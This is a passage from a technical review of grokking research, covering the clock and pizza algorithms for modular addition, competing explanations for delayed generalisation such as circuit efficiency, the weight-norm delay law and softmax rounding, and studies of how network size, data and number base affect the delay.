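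The team named Nanda and colleagues' algorithm the clock. They found that the network with fixed attention used a different one, which they named the pizza. It takes the midpoint between the positions of a and b. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network only has to work out which line, or slice, the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. The resulting score at frequency k is

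$$\left|\cos\left(\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the clock's score. The first factor makes some sums harder than others. With p = 7 and frequency 1, the right answer to 5 + 4 scores 0.90 but the right answer to 6 + 3 scores only 0.22, although both answers are 2. A clock would give both a score of 1. When two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is at the centre whatever their sum, so the network has to rely on circles with other frequencies, where the same two numbers are closer together.

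In the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores from a single circle, and the clock formula explained about 75%. That network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three, while the standard transformer got 100% with three. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between fixed and standard, networks switched quite sharply from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch.

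This comparison leaves out most of the networks the team trained, because it covers only those whose embeddings formed almost perfect circles. Of the one-layer transformers with perfect validation accuracy, 34% met that standard. Others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and the team left those to analyse later.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that clock and pizza are different algorithms. They trained 703 networks with four designs, including the two that Zhong and colleagues compared, and examined each neuron's input before ReLU. It was nearly always a wave in a plus a wave in b, as in Gromov's formula. For both of Zhong and colleagues' designs, these inputs formed the same flat disc, the shape that the pizza algorithm predicts. The disc also appeared in a "clock" network that Zhong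 and colleagues had released. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice.

Their evidence shows that the two designs are much more alike at the neurons' inputs than previously thought, but not that the networks are alike throughout. Zhong and colleagues based their distinction mainly on the final scores, which depended strongly on a−b in one network and much less in the other. Both findings can be true if the later weights combine similar neurons differently.

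It is also unclear whether the conclusion applies to Nanda and colleagues' transformer. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained on 90% of the table with a weight decay of at most 0.0001, whereas Nanda and colleagues used 30% and a weight decay of 1. The clock formula explains 95% of the variance in the original network's scores, compared with 75% for the pizza network, although the two teams calculated these figures somewhat differently. Fourier ablations can't distinguish the two algorithms, because both depend on the same few frequencies. To find out which one the original network uses, someone would have to examine the neurons' inputs in networks trained with the original settings.

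McCracken and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, argue that clock and pizza are two versions of one more general algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and only one number is in both sets. The numbers modulo a prime such as 113 can't be divided into such sets. But a neuron that follows a wave responds to a set of similar numbers, which the team calls an approximate coset, and several neurons together can still single out the answer.

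They tested this on transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. In many set-ups, the networks stayed perfectly accurate when the team replaced the neurons with fitted waves, and the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as their theorem predicts. With a modulus of 66, the networks tended to learn frequencies that divide it exactly. This is good evidence for a shared outline, but the outline is so broad that it fits both the clock and pizza algorithms, so it doesn't identify the steps a particular network takes. Two-layer networks without trainable embeddings are an exception, because they learn nearly every possible frequency instead of a few, and the team doesn't know why.

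### Reordering objects

Modular addition is one example of a group, a set with an operation that combines any two members and can always be undone. Another is the set of 120 ways to reorder five objects, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other. The result can depend on which reordering comes first, so adding angles, which gives the same total in either order, can't be enough.

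*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed a generalisation of the clock based on representation theory, which describes the members of a group as matrices (grids of numbers that act like rotations), so that multiplying two matrices has the same effect as combining the two members. On this account, a network learns such matrices and multiplies them, and the clock is the case where the matrices are rotations of a circle.

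Stander and colleagues reached a different conclusion in 2024. McCracken and colleagues recount that Stander's team trained networks on reorderings under identical conditions and found circuits based on cosets. One coset contains the 24 reorderings that move the first object to third place. If one reordering moves the first object to third place and the next moves whatever is in third place to fifth, the combination moves the first object to fifth. A network can therefore find the answer from several such facts without multiplying matrices.

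Because the training conditions were the same, the disagreement is about how to interpret the networks. The structure of the weights may not resolve it, because the same weights can fit both descriptions. A coset pattern is also a sum of entries from the matrices, much as a square wave is a sum of smooth waves. Better evidence would come from changing a part of the network where the two accounts predict different errors. McCracken and colleagues favour the coset account and suggest that approximate cosets might describe networks trained on any group. They haven't tested the many groups that lie between modular addition and full reordering.

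### Operations without a known circuit

Many other operations are addition or multiplication with different labels. Furuta and colleagues trained transformers that grokked a² + b², a³ ± 2b and ab + a + b modulo 97. The first two add a function of a to a function of b, so Gromov's formula covers them. The third equals (a+1)(b+1) − 1, which is multiplication with every number shifted by one. Polynomials that don't factorise were harder, and the team found no clear wave patterns in networks trained on them.

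Power and colleagues' network failed to learn the polynomial x³ + xy² + y. Gromov's simpler networks also failed to generalise on it, even when trained on more than 90% of the table. This may be because the polynomial mixes sums with products, so a network would have to switch between waves over the numbers and waves over their logarithms. There may well be suitable weights that training doesn't find. Gromov notes that it isn't clear how to predict which functions a given network will generalise on.

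A network can learn modular exponentiation without researchers being able to tell how it computes the answer. Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025), in *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, trained a four-layer transformer to compute aᵇ modulo c, with a and b up to a million and c up to 100. Overall accuracy reached about 80%. Between epochs 1,725 and 1,750, accuracy for the moduli 23, 46, 69 and 92 jumped from 20% to 100%. These are all multiples of 23, so the network had probably learned something they share. But the team found no clear structure when they plotted the embeddings and coloured the numbers by properties such as parity and smallest prime factor.

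There may still be a pattern, because the plots showed only the two or three directions in which the embeddings varied most. Multiplication also seemed to have no pattern until Nguyen put the numbers in a different order. Nguyen has since trained a two-layer transformer that computes aᵇ modulo 41 perfectly, but hasn't yet worked out how it does so.

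## Why does generalisation come so long after memorisation?

Once a network fits its training data, the loss is close to zero, and so is its gradient, which the optimiser uses to calculate each change to the weights. Any further change to the network must therefore come from a slow process, and explanations of grokking differ mainly in what that process is. In most of the standard experiments, it is weight decay. But some networks grok without weight decay, so researchers have also proposed late feature learning, instabilities in the optimiser and rounding errors.

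### The cheaper solution

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark related the delay to the weight norm, the overall size of the weights. Training loss plotted against this norm is L-shaped, high when the weights are too small to fit the data and low at every larger size. Held-out loss is U-shaped, low only in a middle range. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training data while its held-out loss is still high, and weight decay then slowly shrinks the weights into the middle range. Liu and colleagues produced grokking on images by starting with unusually large weights.

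*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma et al., 2023) proposes a reason why the solution with smaller weights should be the one that computes the rule. A memorising solution and a generalising solution can both give the right training answers high scores, but the generalising one can do so with a smaller weight norm. The memorising solution appears first because it is quicker to learn. Weight decay then shrinks both, which raises the training loss slightly, and the gradient rebuilds the generalising solution because it lowers the loss more for the same amount of weight. Over many steps, the network comes to rely on the rule.

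This fits what Nanda and colleagues saw inside their transformer. The circuit for the rule formed gradually while the memorised answers were still there. Held-out accuracy jumped only when weight decay removed the memorised part, which until then had added misleading scores on unseen sums.

The cost of memorising grows with the number of examples, because each one has to be stored, whereas the cost of the rule stays about the same. Suppose that storing an example costs one unit of weight norm and the rule costs 600. (Real costs don't add up so neatly.) With 1,000 training examples the rule is cheaper, and with 400 memorising is. Varma and colleagues drew two predictions from the existence of such a critical size, and observed both:

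- **Ungrokking.** A network that has grokked goes back to poor held-out accuracy if training continues on a dataset smaller than the critical size.
- **Semi-grokking.** Near the critical size, where the two solutions cost about the same, a network improves late but only reaches partial held-out accuracy.

Ungrokking is the more telling result because slowness in finding the rule would not explain why a network later loses it while still fitting its training data.

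### How long it takes to shrink the weights

The time that weight decay needs can be estimated with a short calculation. Call the learning rate η and the weight decay λ. AdamW multiplies every weight by (1 − ηλ) at each step, apart from the change due to the gradient. If the gradient is negligible after memorisation, the squared norm V after t further steps is

$$V_t = (1-\eta\lambda)^{2t}\,V_{\text{mem}} \approx e^{-2\eta\lambda t}\,V_{\text{mem}}$$

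where V_mem is its value at memorisation. The 2 comes from squaring. If the network generalises when V has fallen to V_post, the delay is

$$t = \frac{\ln(V_{\text{mem}}/V_{\text{post}})}{2\eta\lambda}$$

With η = 0.001, λ = 1 and a tenfold fall in V, this gives a delay of about 1,150 steps. Halving either the learning rate or the weight decay doubles the delay, while a hundredfold fall in V takes only twice as long as a tenfold one.

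Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) derived a law of the same form in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* and compared it with 293 training runs. Most of the runs trained a one-layer transformer on half of a modular addition table. With a modulus of 97, η = 0.001 and λ = 1, V fell from about 3,900 to about 300. The formula above gives a delay of about 1,280 steps, and the measured delay averaged 1,000 steps over ten seeds.

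The law also did well when Truong and colleagues varied weight decay between 0.1 and 1. Multiplying the delay by λ and dividing it by ln(V_mem/V_post) should give 1/(2η), which is 500 at this learning rate. The measured values were 625, 530, 447 and 434. At a weight decay of 0.01 or less, no network grokked within 15,000 steps. They attribute this to the lack of a gap between the two norms, but at 0.01 a tenfold fall in V would take about 115,000 steps, so the runs may have been too short. At a weight decay of 5, the networks never grokked because their weights shrank too much for them to memorise the data first.

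One of their conclusions seems to come from a missing factor of two. They measured V shrinking towards its final value by about 0.14% per step, compared this with ηλ (0.1%), and concluded that AdamW speeds up the contraction by about 40%. But weight decay alone shrinks the squared norm by 2ηλ, or 0.2%, per step. The measured rate is slower, as one would expect if gradients were rebuilding some of the weights.

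The law does worse in other comparisons:

- **Learning rate.** Cutting it from 0.001 to 0.0001 should multiply the delay by ten if the norms stay the same. The average time to generalise rose from 1,760 steps to about 100,000, or 57 times as long.
- **Modulus.** Across seven moduli from 53 to 127, predicted and measured delays were strongly correlated (0.91). But the predictions only ranged from 1,004 to 1,679 steps, whereas the average delays ranged from 585 to 2,086.
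- **Operation.** With a modulus of 97, multiplication had a delay of 3,320 steps and addition 960. Truong and colleagues attribute this to multiplication's larger norm at memorisation. But only the logarithm of the norm ratio matters, and for multiplication that is only about 1.2 times as large, which can't explain a delay 3.5 times as long.

The difference between multiplication and addition is also odd because multiplication is addition with different labels, except for the products with zero. Those products fill 193 of the 9,409 cells, and it isn't clear whether they could account for the extra 2,360 steps.

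A larger problem is that networks with less training data can take far longer than the law suggests. Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, trained one-layer transformers on 30% of the addition table for 113, with a learning rate of 0.0006 and a weight decay of 1. At these settings, a tenfold fall in V should take about 1,900 steps. Only 8 of 25 networks passed 95% held-out accuracy within 50,000 steps, and those 8 took 37,350 steps on average. If unopposed shrinking alone caused that delay, V would have had to fall by a factor of about 10¹⁹.

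The assumption that the gradient is negligible probably fails here. Shrinking every weight by the same factor can't by itself turn stored answers into a rule, so the gradient has to make that change. In a ReLU network without biases, for example, uniform shrinking scales all the scores equally, and the highest stays highest. If the rule needs only a slightly smaller weight norm than memorising to produce the same scores, as circuit efficiency implies for small training sets, weight will move slowly from memorising to the rule. The formula therefore gives a rough time scale for weight decay, and the delay is close to it only when the rule needs a much smaller norm.

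### Learning features late

Kumar and colleagues (2023) proposed another explanation, that grokking is a transition from lazy to rich training. In lazy training, the network's weights hardly change, so it behaves like a linear model that combines a fixed set of features, most of them useless for the task. In rich training, the features themselves change. On this account, the network first fits the training data with roughly its initial features, and generalises once it has learned better ones. Lyu and colleagues (2023) proved that large initial weights and small weight decay can cause a sharp transition of this kind.

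To test the idea, Kumar and colleagues multiplied the network's output by a constant α. A larger α makes training lazier, because a tiny change in the weights can change the output a lot. With squared error as the loss, this scaling also multiplies the gradient by roughly α², so they divided the learning rate by α² to keep the steps the same size.

Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026) argue in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* that this control doesn't work for the usual grokking transformers, which use AdamW and cross-entropy, a loss based on the probability of the right answer. AdamW divides each gradient by a running measure of its size, so α largely cancels out. Dividing the learning rate by α² then makes the steps smaller instead of keeping them the same. It also weakens weight decay, because each step shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ. With α = 10,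 the steps and the shrinkage would both be 100 times smaller, and the network would take longer to generalise whether or not its training was lazy.

Singh and colleagues trained transformers on modular addition. A larger α slowed grokking when they divided the learning rate by α², as the lazy-to-rich account predicts, but sped it up when they kept the learning rate at 0.001. They also measured how many independent directions the network's final representations of the training sums effectively used. This number changed continuously during training, with no early period in which the features stayed fixed.

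These results are evidence against a lazy first stage in this type of transformer. Kumar and colleagues may still be right about networks trained with squared error and plain gradient descent, where the correction is valid. Features can also change without becoming useful. The network might fit its data mainly with poor features while slowly building better ones. That process would be hard to distinguish from the one Varma and colleagues describe.

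### Grokking without weight decay

Power and colleagues' best-known run had no weight decay, so something else must have kept changing that network after it had fitted its training data. Thilak and colleagues (2022) proposed that the cause was an instability in adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which they called the slingshot mechanism. Late in training, the loss repeatedly settles and then spikes, and generalisation tends to come with these spikes. The spikes probably occur because Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so after a long period of tiny gradients, even a small disturbance can produce a large step.

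Slingshots can't be necessary for grokking, because Gromov's networks grokked under plain gradient descent, which does no such division. All the transformer designs that Singh and colleagues compared for slingshots generalised, but only some showed them.

Prieto and colleagues (2025) asked why so many networks fail to grok without weight decay, and attributed the failure to rounding. A network turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Once the network gets every training answer right, it can lower its loss further by scaling up its scores, without learning anything new. Eventually the right answer's exponential is so large that adding the others no longer changes the stored sum. With only one other answer, this happens in the usual 32-bit arithmetic when the right answer's score is about 17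 higher. The computer then records a probability of exactly 1 and a loss of exactly 0, and the gradient for the right answer's score vanishes, so training stalls before the network can generalise.

On this account, weight decay helps partly by keeping the scores small enough for the arithmetic to work. Prieto and colleagues tested this with two changes to training:

- **StableMax** replaces the exponential in softmax with a function that grows more slowly, so that small terms don't disappear from the sum.
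- **OrthoGrad** removes the part of each gradient that points along the current weights, so that the optimiser can't lower the loss just by scaling the weights up.

With either change, networks could generalise without weight decay. Gromov's results are also consistent with this explanation, because those networks used squared error, which involves no softmax and does not keep falling as scores grow. Power and colleagues' run is harder to explain, because it used softmax and no weight decay but still generalised. The stall must therefore depend on other details of training.

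### Changing the network to test the causes

Hampton and colleagues combined several changes that had been found to speed up grokking together and tested each combination on addition modulo 113. The most important was projection, which rescales the network's internal vector for each token to length 1 after every layer. They also fixed the length of the readout weights, which turn the last vector into scores, multiplied the scores by 1 or 10, and set weight decay to 1 or 0. They trained ten networks for each of the 16 combinations. With weight decay, the average number of epochs to 95% held-out accuracy was:

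| Readout weights | Scores multiplied by | Without projection | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 1 | 44,100 (2 of 10 networks) | 4,500 |
| Free | 10 | 21,900 | 2,760 |
| Fixed length | 1 | 24,680 | 660 |
| Fixed length | 10 | 9,420 | 820 |

All ten networks succeeded in each of the other cells of the table. Projection made grokking 8 to 37 times as fast, although the 44,100 figure is an average over only two networks.

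Without weight decay, projection worked only with fixed readout weights. All ten networks generalised after about 1,240 epochs when both were used and the scores were multiplied by 10, but none did within 50,000 epochs when projection was used with free readout weights. The rounding account predicts roughly this result, because when the vector has a fixed length, the scores can grow without limit only if the readout weights are free. Hampton and colleagues didn't check for rounding errors, and they note that projection changes both the size of the scores and the shape of the representation, so we can't tell from their comparisons which of the two matters.

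Fast grokking was not always reliable. The full set of changes, which also included sines and cosines in the starting embeddings, worked in all ten runs for multiplication modulo 113, but in only one for subtraction and none for addition modulo 59. Two-layer networks with these changes passed 95% after about 1,600 epochs instead of 18,400. However, only 20 of 25 were still above 95% at epoch 50,000, compared with 23 of 25 ordinary networks. A method that shortens the delay may therefore produce a less stable solution.

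Singh and colleagues changed the position of layer normalisation, a standard operation that gives each token's vector the same average and spread. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, using Nanda and colleagues' settings. Normalising the input to the neurons gave the fastest grokking. Normalising the whole input to the attention layer helped only slightly. When they normalised only the part that determines how much attention each token gets, the model did not generalise within 10,000 epochs.

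They traced the main benefit of normalisation to the removal of a shortcut. At each training step of a network without normalisation, they measured what the training loss would be if the vectors entering the neurons all had length 1. This loss was high while the network was memorising and fell as it grokked. So the memorising network relied on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions, and normalising the vectors prevents this. Layer normalisation doesn't seem to replace weight decay, though. When Hampton and colleagues used it instead of projection, with no weight decay, none of their ten networks generalised. Layer normalisation includes an adjustable scale, so the scores could still grow.

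Grokfast (Lee et al., 2024) treats the gradients from successive training steps as a signal over time and amplifies the parts that vary slowly. This speeds up grokking, which suggests that the push towards the general rule is weak but steady, while faster changes in the gradients mostly concern individual training examples. But almost every explanation of the delay involves such a push, so the result doesn't help much in choosing between them.

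*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) describes GrokAlign, which trains the network so that, at each training example, a small change to the input alters the output only if it moves the input along that example's own direction. Walker and colleagues proved that this alignment gives the lowest training loss when the data are sparse and the size of the network's response to such changes is limited. They report that GrokAlign significantly speeds up grokking. In a one-layer transformer trained on modular arithmetic in the ordinary way, a weaker form of the alignment rose along with held-out accuracy. They compare their limit on the response to the effect of weight decay, so GrokAlign may speed up grokking for much the same reason that weight decay does.

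### Proofs in simpler models

It is hard to prove which of these processes causes the delay in a transformer. Proofs are possible in simpler models, and two from 2026 give quite different causes.

*To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proves that grokking occurs in ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. The model has more weights than training examples, so the examples affect only some directions in the space of possible weights. Gradient descent quickly fits the data in those directions. In the remaining directions the gradient of the training loss is zero, so only weight decay shrinks the random starting values there, multiplying them by (1 − ηλ) at each step, as in the calculation above. Until they shrink, these values cause errors on new examples but not on the training examples.

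In one of their experimental settings, with 100 examples, 1,000 weights, η = 1 and λ = 0.0001, their bound implies that the held-out error can't fall to 0.01 before about step 12,000. Their formula for the training error, with a standard estimate for one of its terms, implies that the training error reaches the same level within about 1,500 steps. With a tenth of the weight decay, the held-out error would take ten times as long to reach it. Two-layer ReLU networks trained to output zero for every input responded similarly to these settings.

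This model's features stay fixed during training, so a delay doesn't require a transition from lazy to rich training. The delay also doesn't involve two competing circuits. Xu and colleagues point out that the earlier theorem by Lyu and colleagues doesn't establish grokking, because it doesn't guarantee that training ends at the best solution.

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, proved that grokking can happen without any weight decay. Their model has to say whether an example belongs to class +1 or −1. One input, the core feature, always gives the class, but its value is tiny: ε times the class, with ε perhaps 0.01. The other inputs are random noise. The model's output is

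$$f = u\,v\,x_{\text{core}} + w_1 z_1 + \dots + w_d z_d$$

where the z's are the noise inputs and u, v and the w's are the weights. With 400 examples and 360 noise inputs, chance patterns in the noise are enough to fit nearly all the training labels, and the model finds them quickly. The core feature's contribution, θ = εuv, grows slowly because ε is small and because u and v each need the other to be large before they can grow quickly. Each tenfold reduction in the starting value of θ adds the same amount of time to the delay.

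Accuracy lags behind the learning of the core feature. Their formulas give a held-out accuracy of only about 63% when θ is halfway to its final value of 1, and 95% when θ is about 0.83. The noise weights shrink as θ grows, so most of the improvement comes near the end. If there are almost as many noise inputs as examples, the noise weights are larger, and accuracy can remain low even when θ is close to 1.

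The delay ends only because the model can't fit the labels perfectly using the noise inputs. A small training error remains, and its gradient keeps increasing θ. With more noise inputs than examples, the model could use them to fit every label exactly, the gradient would vanish, and the model would never learn to use the core feature.

In this model, weight decay lengthens the delay, and with ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.001 it prevents the model from reaching 95%. This is because it penalises the rule more than the noise weights that fit the labels. When ε is 0.01, u and v must both be about 10 to bring θ up to 1, which adds 200 to the squared norm, while the noise weights add only about 9.

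### Which explanations conflict?

Researchers disagree on whether the weights must shrink for grokking to occur. Truong and colleagues present a theorem that, with weight decay, generalisation can be delayed only if the squared norm of the weights is larger at memorisation than after generalisation. They support it with 15 networks that generalised without a delay on sparse parity (the parity of a few chosen bits out of many) and whose norm grew after they had fitted the data. But Gning and Dohmatob's model can grok while its norm increases about twentyfold, even with a weight decay of 0.0001. The theorem assumes that the gradient vanishes at memorisation, which isn't true of that model, so it doesn't give a general condition for grokking. Gning and Dohmatob also cite Notsawo and colleagues (2025), who found that a falling norm is not a universal sign of generalisation.

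Researchers also disagree about the first stage of training in transformers that learn modular addition with AdamW. For these networks, Singh and colleagues' evidence of continuous feature change is stronger than the evidence for lazy training, because the test that supported lazy training also changed the learning rate and weight decay. The lazy-to-rich account is still a good candidate for networks trained with squared error and plain gradient descent.

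Circuit efficiency and rounding errors are compatible explanations. Weight decay could both make the rule the more efficient solution and keep the scores small enough that rounding doesn't erase the gradients. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could train networks with StableMax but no weight decay, then cut the training set below the critical size. If the networks still lost the rule, efficiency under weight decay couldn't be the reason.

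For the standard set-up, a small transformer with strong weight decay, the circuit efficiency explanation has the best support, because it predicted ungrokking and explains why small training sets lead to long delays. It doesn't yet predict how long those delays last. The norm formula does, but its prediction for Hampton and colleagues' unmodified one-layer networks was too short by a factor of about 20.

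## When does the delay occur, and can it be foreseen?

Whether a network groks depends on its size, the number of different training examples and how the numbers are written. Researchers can predict some of these effects before training. Predicting when a particular run will generalise is much harder. When researchers tested warning signs on arithmetic runs that never generalise, the signs gave many false alarms.

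### Network size

Song and Ye trained two-layer transformers of many widths on half of the table for division modulo a prime. The smallest networks learned neither half of the table within 5,000 epochs. Somewhat larger ones generalised without delay. Even larger ones fitted the training half first and generalised later.

It is surprising that some networks generalised immediately, because many of them had enough capacity to memorise the whole training set. Song and Ye measured this capacity by training networks on random answers, which have no rule to learn, and calculating how much information the networks had stored. A random choice among V symbols takes log₂V bits to store. Each extra parameter added about 0.785 bits of capacity.

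With p = 113, half of the table contains 6,328 divisions. The network chooses each answer from 115 symbols (the 113 numbers, a division sign and an equals sign), so memorising the training half takes

$$6{,}328 \times \log_2 115 \approx 43{,}300 \text{ bits}$$

A network with about 55,000 parameters has just enough capacity for that. Song and Ye suggest that networks slightly above this size don't grok because they memorise too slowly. The time a network needed to fit random answers depended mainly on f, the share of its capacity that the data would fill:

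$$T_{\text{mem}} \approx 12.07\, e^{11.11 f} \text{ epochs}$$

For a network with 200,000 parameters, f is about 0.28 and memorising takes about 259 epochs. For one with one million parameters, f is about 0.055 and memorising takes about 22 epochs. Larger networks also learn the division rule faster, but the time this takes falls less steeply with size. At some size, memorising therefore becomes as fast as generalising, and grokking should begin near that size.

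Across ten primes from 97 to 139, the sizes predicted from this crossing point were in almost the same order as the sizes at which grokking began (a rank correlation of 0.988), but the actual sizes were about a third smaller than predicted. Song and Ye acknowledge that this isn't an independent forecast, because they measured the time to generalise in the same runs as the delay. The method also needs recalibrating for other training settings. When they varied the weight decay, they could locate both the crossing point and the start of grokking in only 19 of 42 cases, and grokking typically began at a size more than 60% below the prediction.

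Their definition of grokking is broad, since a network size counts if all ten seeds have a delay of at least one epoch. With p = 113, networks of width 62 (about 138,000 parameters) qualified with a smallest delay of two epochs, or 26 steps, which is too short to call "long after" fitting the data.

Their measurements also make memorising look slower than it is. They trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. They left it on when measuring training accuracy but turned it off for held-out accuracy. Networks trained on random answers reached the threshold 2 to 14 times sooner when measured without dropout, and the difference was largest for narrow networks. Some of the small networks that seemed to generalise immediately may therefore have memorised first.

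Song and Ye also predicted that consistent grokking would disappear at large primes. For this they fitted a formula to each of the two times, using a narrower range of f. With P for the number of parameters, the formulas are

$$T_{\text{gen}} \approx 8.02 \times 10^8\, p^{-0.452} P^{-1.11} \qquad T_{\text{mem}} \approx 2.94\, e^{15.5 f}$$

For p = 113, memorising is faster than generalising only between about 240,000 and five million parameters. This range narrows as p increases, because a larger prime means a larger table and more to memorise, and it disappears near p = 168 (95% interval 149 to 193). For larger primes, the formulas predict that generalising is faster at every model size.

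Tests on larger primes broadly agreed with the predicted limit. At 193, 197 and 199, none of the sizes tested grokked with all ten seeds. There were five exceptions above the limit, at 173, 181 and 191. Some individual runs also still grokked, with a delay in 30 of 190 runs at p = 199. The limit therefore applies only to grokking with every seed, and it would probably look higher with fewer than ten seeds per size.

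### Enough examples, and the right base

A larger prime changes the task as well as the amount of training data. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026) varied only the amount of data. The task was one step of the Collatz rule, which halves an even number n and replaces an odd n with 3n+1. A transformer took the digits of n as input and output the digits of the result.

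In both bases 6 and 8, every network fitted its training set within 1,500 steps. Accuracy on other integers passed 90% at about the same time if the training set contained enough different integers, but rose slowly over tens of thousands of steps if it contained few. In early base-8 runs on integers up to 10,000, for example, a network trained on 2,000 integers took 30,000 steps to reach 90%, while one trained on 5,000 took 4,000.

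The main experiments used integers up to 200,000. To reach 90% accuracy within 30,000 steps, networks needed about 410 different training integers in base 6 and about 6,200 in base 8.

The likely reason is the carry. To compute 3n+1, one multiplies each digit by 3, adds the incoming carry (0, 1 or 2) and passes on the number of times the base fits into the result. In base 6, the digit 5 gives 15, 16 or 17, and 6 fits into each of these twice, so the outgoing carry is always 2. The other base-6 digits also pass on the same carry whatever they receive. In base 8, the digit 5 passes on 1 if the incoming carry is 0, and 2 otherwise. A few such digits in a row can pass a change in the last digit all the way to the front:

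| Calculation | In base 6 | In base 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 169 + 1 = 508 | 441 → 2204 | 251 → 0774 |
| 3 × 173 + 1 = 520 | 445 → 2224 | 255 → 1010 |

In both bases, the two inputs differ only in the last digit. One digit of the answer changes in base 6, and all four change in base 8.

Gomezjurado Gonzalez turned this into a carry measure that anyone can calculate before training. It is the largest change in the probabilities of the outgoing carries that changing the incoming carry can cause when the digit is random. For 3n+1, it is zero if 3 divides the base b, and 1/b for the other bases in the experiment.

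Input length was a rival explanation, since numbers have fewer digits in larger bases. Both explanations predict the same order for bases 2, 8, 16 and 24, so Gomezjurado Gonzalez added bases 6 and 12. The plan, written before training, listed three comparisons for which the explanations predict different orders: 6 with 8, 6 with 16, and 12 with 16. A result would count only if the difference between the bases was larger than the difference between two seeds of the same base.

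| Base | Carry measure | Digits in 200,000 | Training integers needed (mean of two seeds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 7 | 410 |
| 12 | 0 | 5 | 1,700 |
| 24 | 0 | 4 | 2,030 |
| 16 | 1/16 | 5 | 5,460 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 6 | 6,230 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 18 | 7,330 |

All three comparisons favoured the carry explanation. Base 6 needed about one-fifteenth as many integers as base 8, even though its inputs are longer. Planning the comparisons in advance made the evidence more convincing, because number bases have many properties and one of them would probably have fitted six results by chance.

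In a second planned experiment, which gives even better evidence, Gomezjurado Gonzalez replaced 3n+1 with 5n+1, for which the carry measure is zero only in bases divisible by 5. Base 10 then needed only about 470 integers, while the number base 6 needed rose from 410 to about 10,000. So base 6 has no general advantage, and a base's performance depends on how it fits the calculation.

The carry measure doesn't explain why base 24 needs five times as many integers as base 6, since both have a measure of zero. Gomezjurado Gonzalez noticed afterwards that a base with more digit symbols has more input patterns to cover, but hasn't tested whether this explains the difference.

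The data threshold resembles the critical dataset size in the circuit efficiency explanation, as Gomezjurado Gonzalez points out. But in that explanation weight decay drives generalisation. With a learning rate of at most 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.01, it could shrink the weights of these networks by no more than 3% in 30,000 steps, so something else probably drove their slow improvement.

### Is the jump really sudden?

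An all-or-nothing score can make gradual progress look sudden. If errors are independent, a model whose accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 70% to 90% will get five-digit answers exactly right 3%, then 17%, then 59% of the time. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), about abilities that seemed to appear abruptly as language models grew. When they scored the arithmetic of GPT-3 models by how many tokens were wrong, much of the apparent jump became a smooth improvement.

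This argument applies to the Collatz networks, which had to get every digit right. It explains less about modular addition, where the answer is a single token. Partial progress on that token would lower the loss, but in Power and colleagues' best-known run the held-out loss got worse for most of the delay, so any progress during that time was internal to the network.

Nanda and colleagues could measure such progress because they knew the five key frequencies that their finished network used. They examined copies saved earlier in training with two progress measures:

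- The restricted loss is the loss after removing everything except the key frequencies from the network's scores. It falls as the circuit for the rule forms, even if memorised answers still spoil the full output.
- The excluded loss is the loss on the training data after removing only the key frequencies. It is low while the network can answer from memory and rises as the network comes to depend on the rule.

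With these measures they divided the main run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fell, and restricted loss stayed high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while training and held-out loss stayed roughly flat |
| Clean-up | 9,400 to 14,000 | Held-out loss dropped suddenly as weight decay removed the memorised answers |

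These measures couldn't have predicted the jump, though, because Nanda and colleagues only learned the key frequencies from the finished network.

A plateau followed by a jump doesn't require memorisation either. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak and colleagues studied sparse parity. In a typical version of this task, a network receives 50 random bits and has to output the parity of three of them, without being told which three. They trained mainly on fresh examples, so the network had no fixed training set to memorise. Accuracy still stayed near chance for a long time, then rose quickly.

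Barak and colleagues showed that the gradient is slightly different for the relevant bits from the start, and that the weights attached to them grow steadily while accuracy remains near chance. The network is therefore not searching blindly through the 19,600 possible sets of three bits, although its eventual success could look like a lucky find.

Internal changes can also continue long after the jump. Gomezjurado Gonzalez took a base-8 Collatz network that had generalised near step 44,000 and froze copies of its encoder, the half that reads the input, from different points in training. Each copy was paired with a new decoder, the half that writes the answer, and the decoder was trained for 1,000 steps on 1,000 integers. Accuracy was 33% with the encoder from step 10,000, 60% with the one from step 50,000 and 93% with the one from step 200,000. Most of the improvement came after the original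 network had generalised, though the experiment used a single seed.

### Misleading measurements

Researchers often look for hidden progress with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read some fact from a network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, they may conclude that the network has learned to compute that fact.

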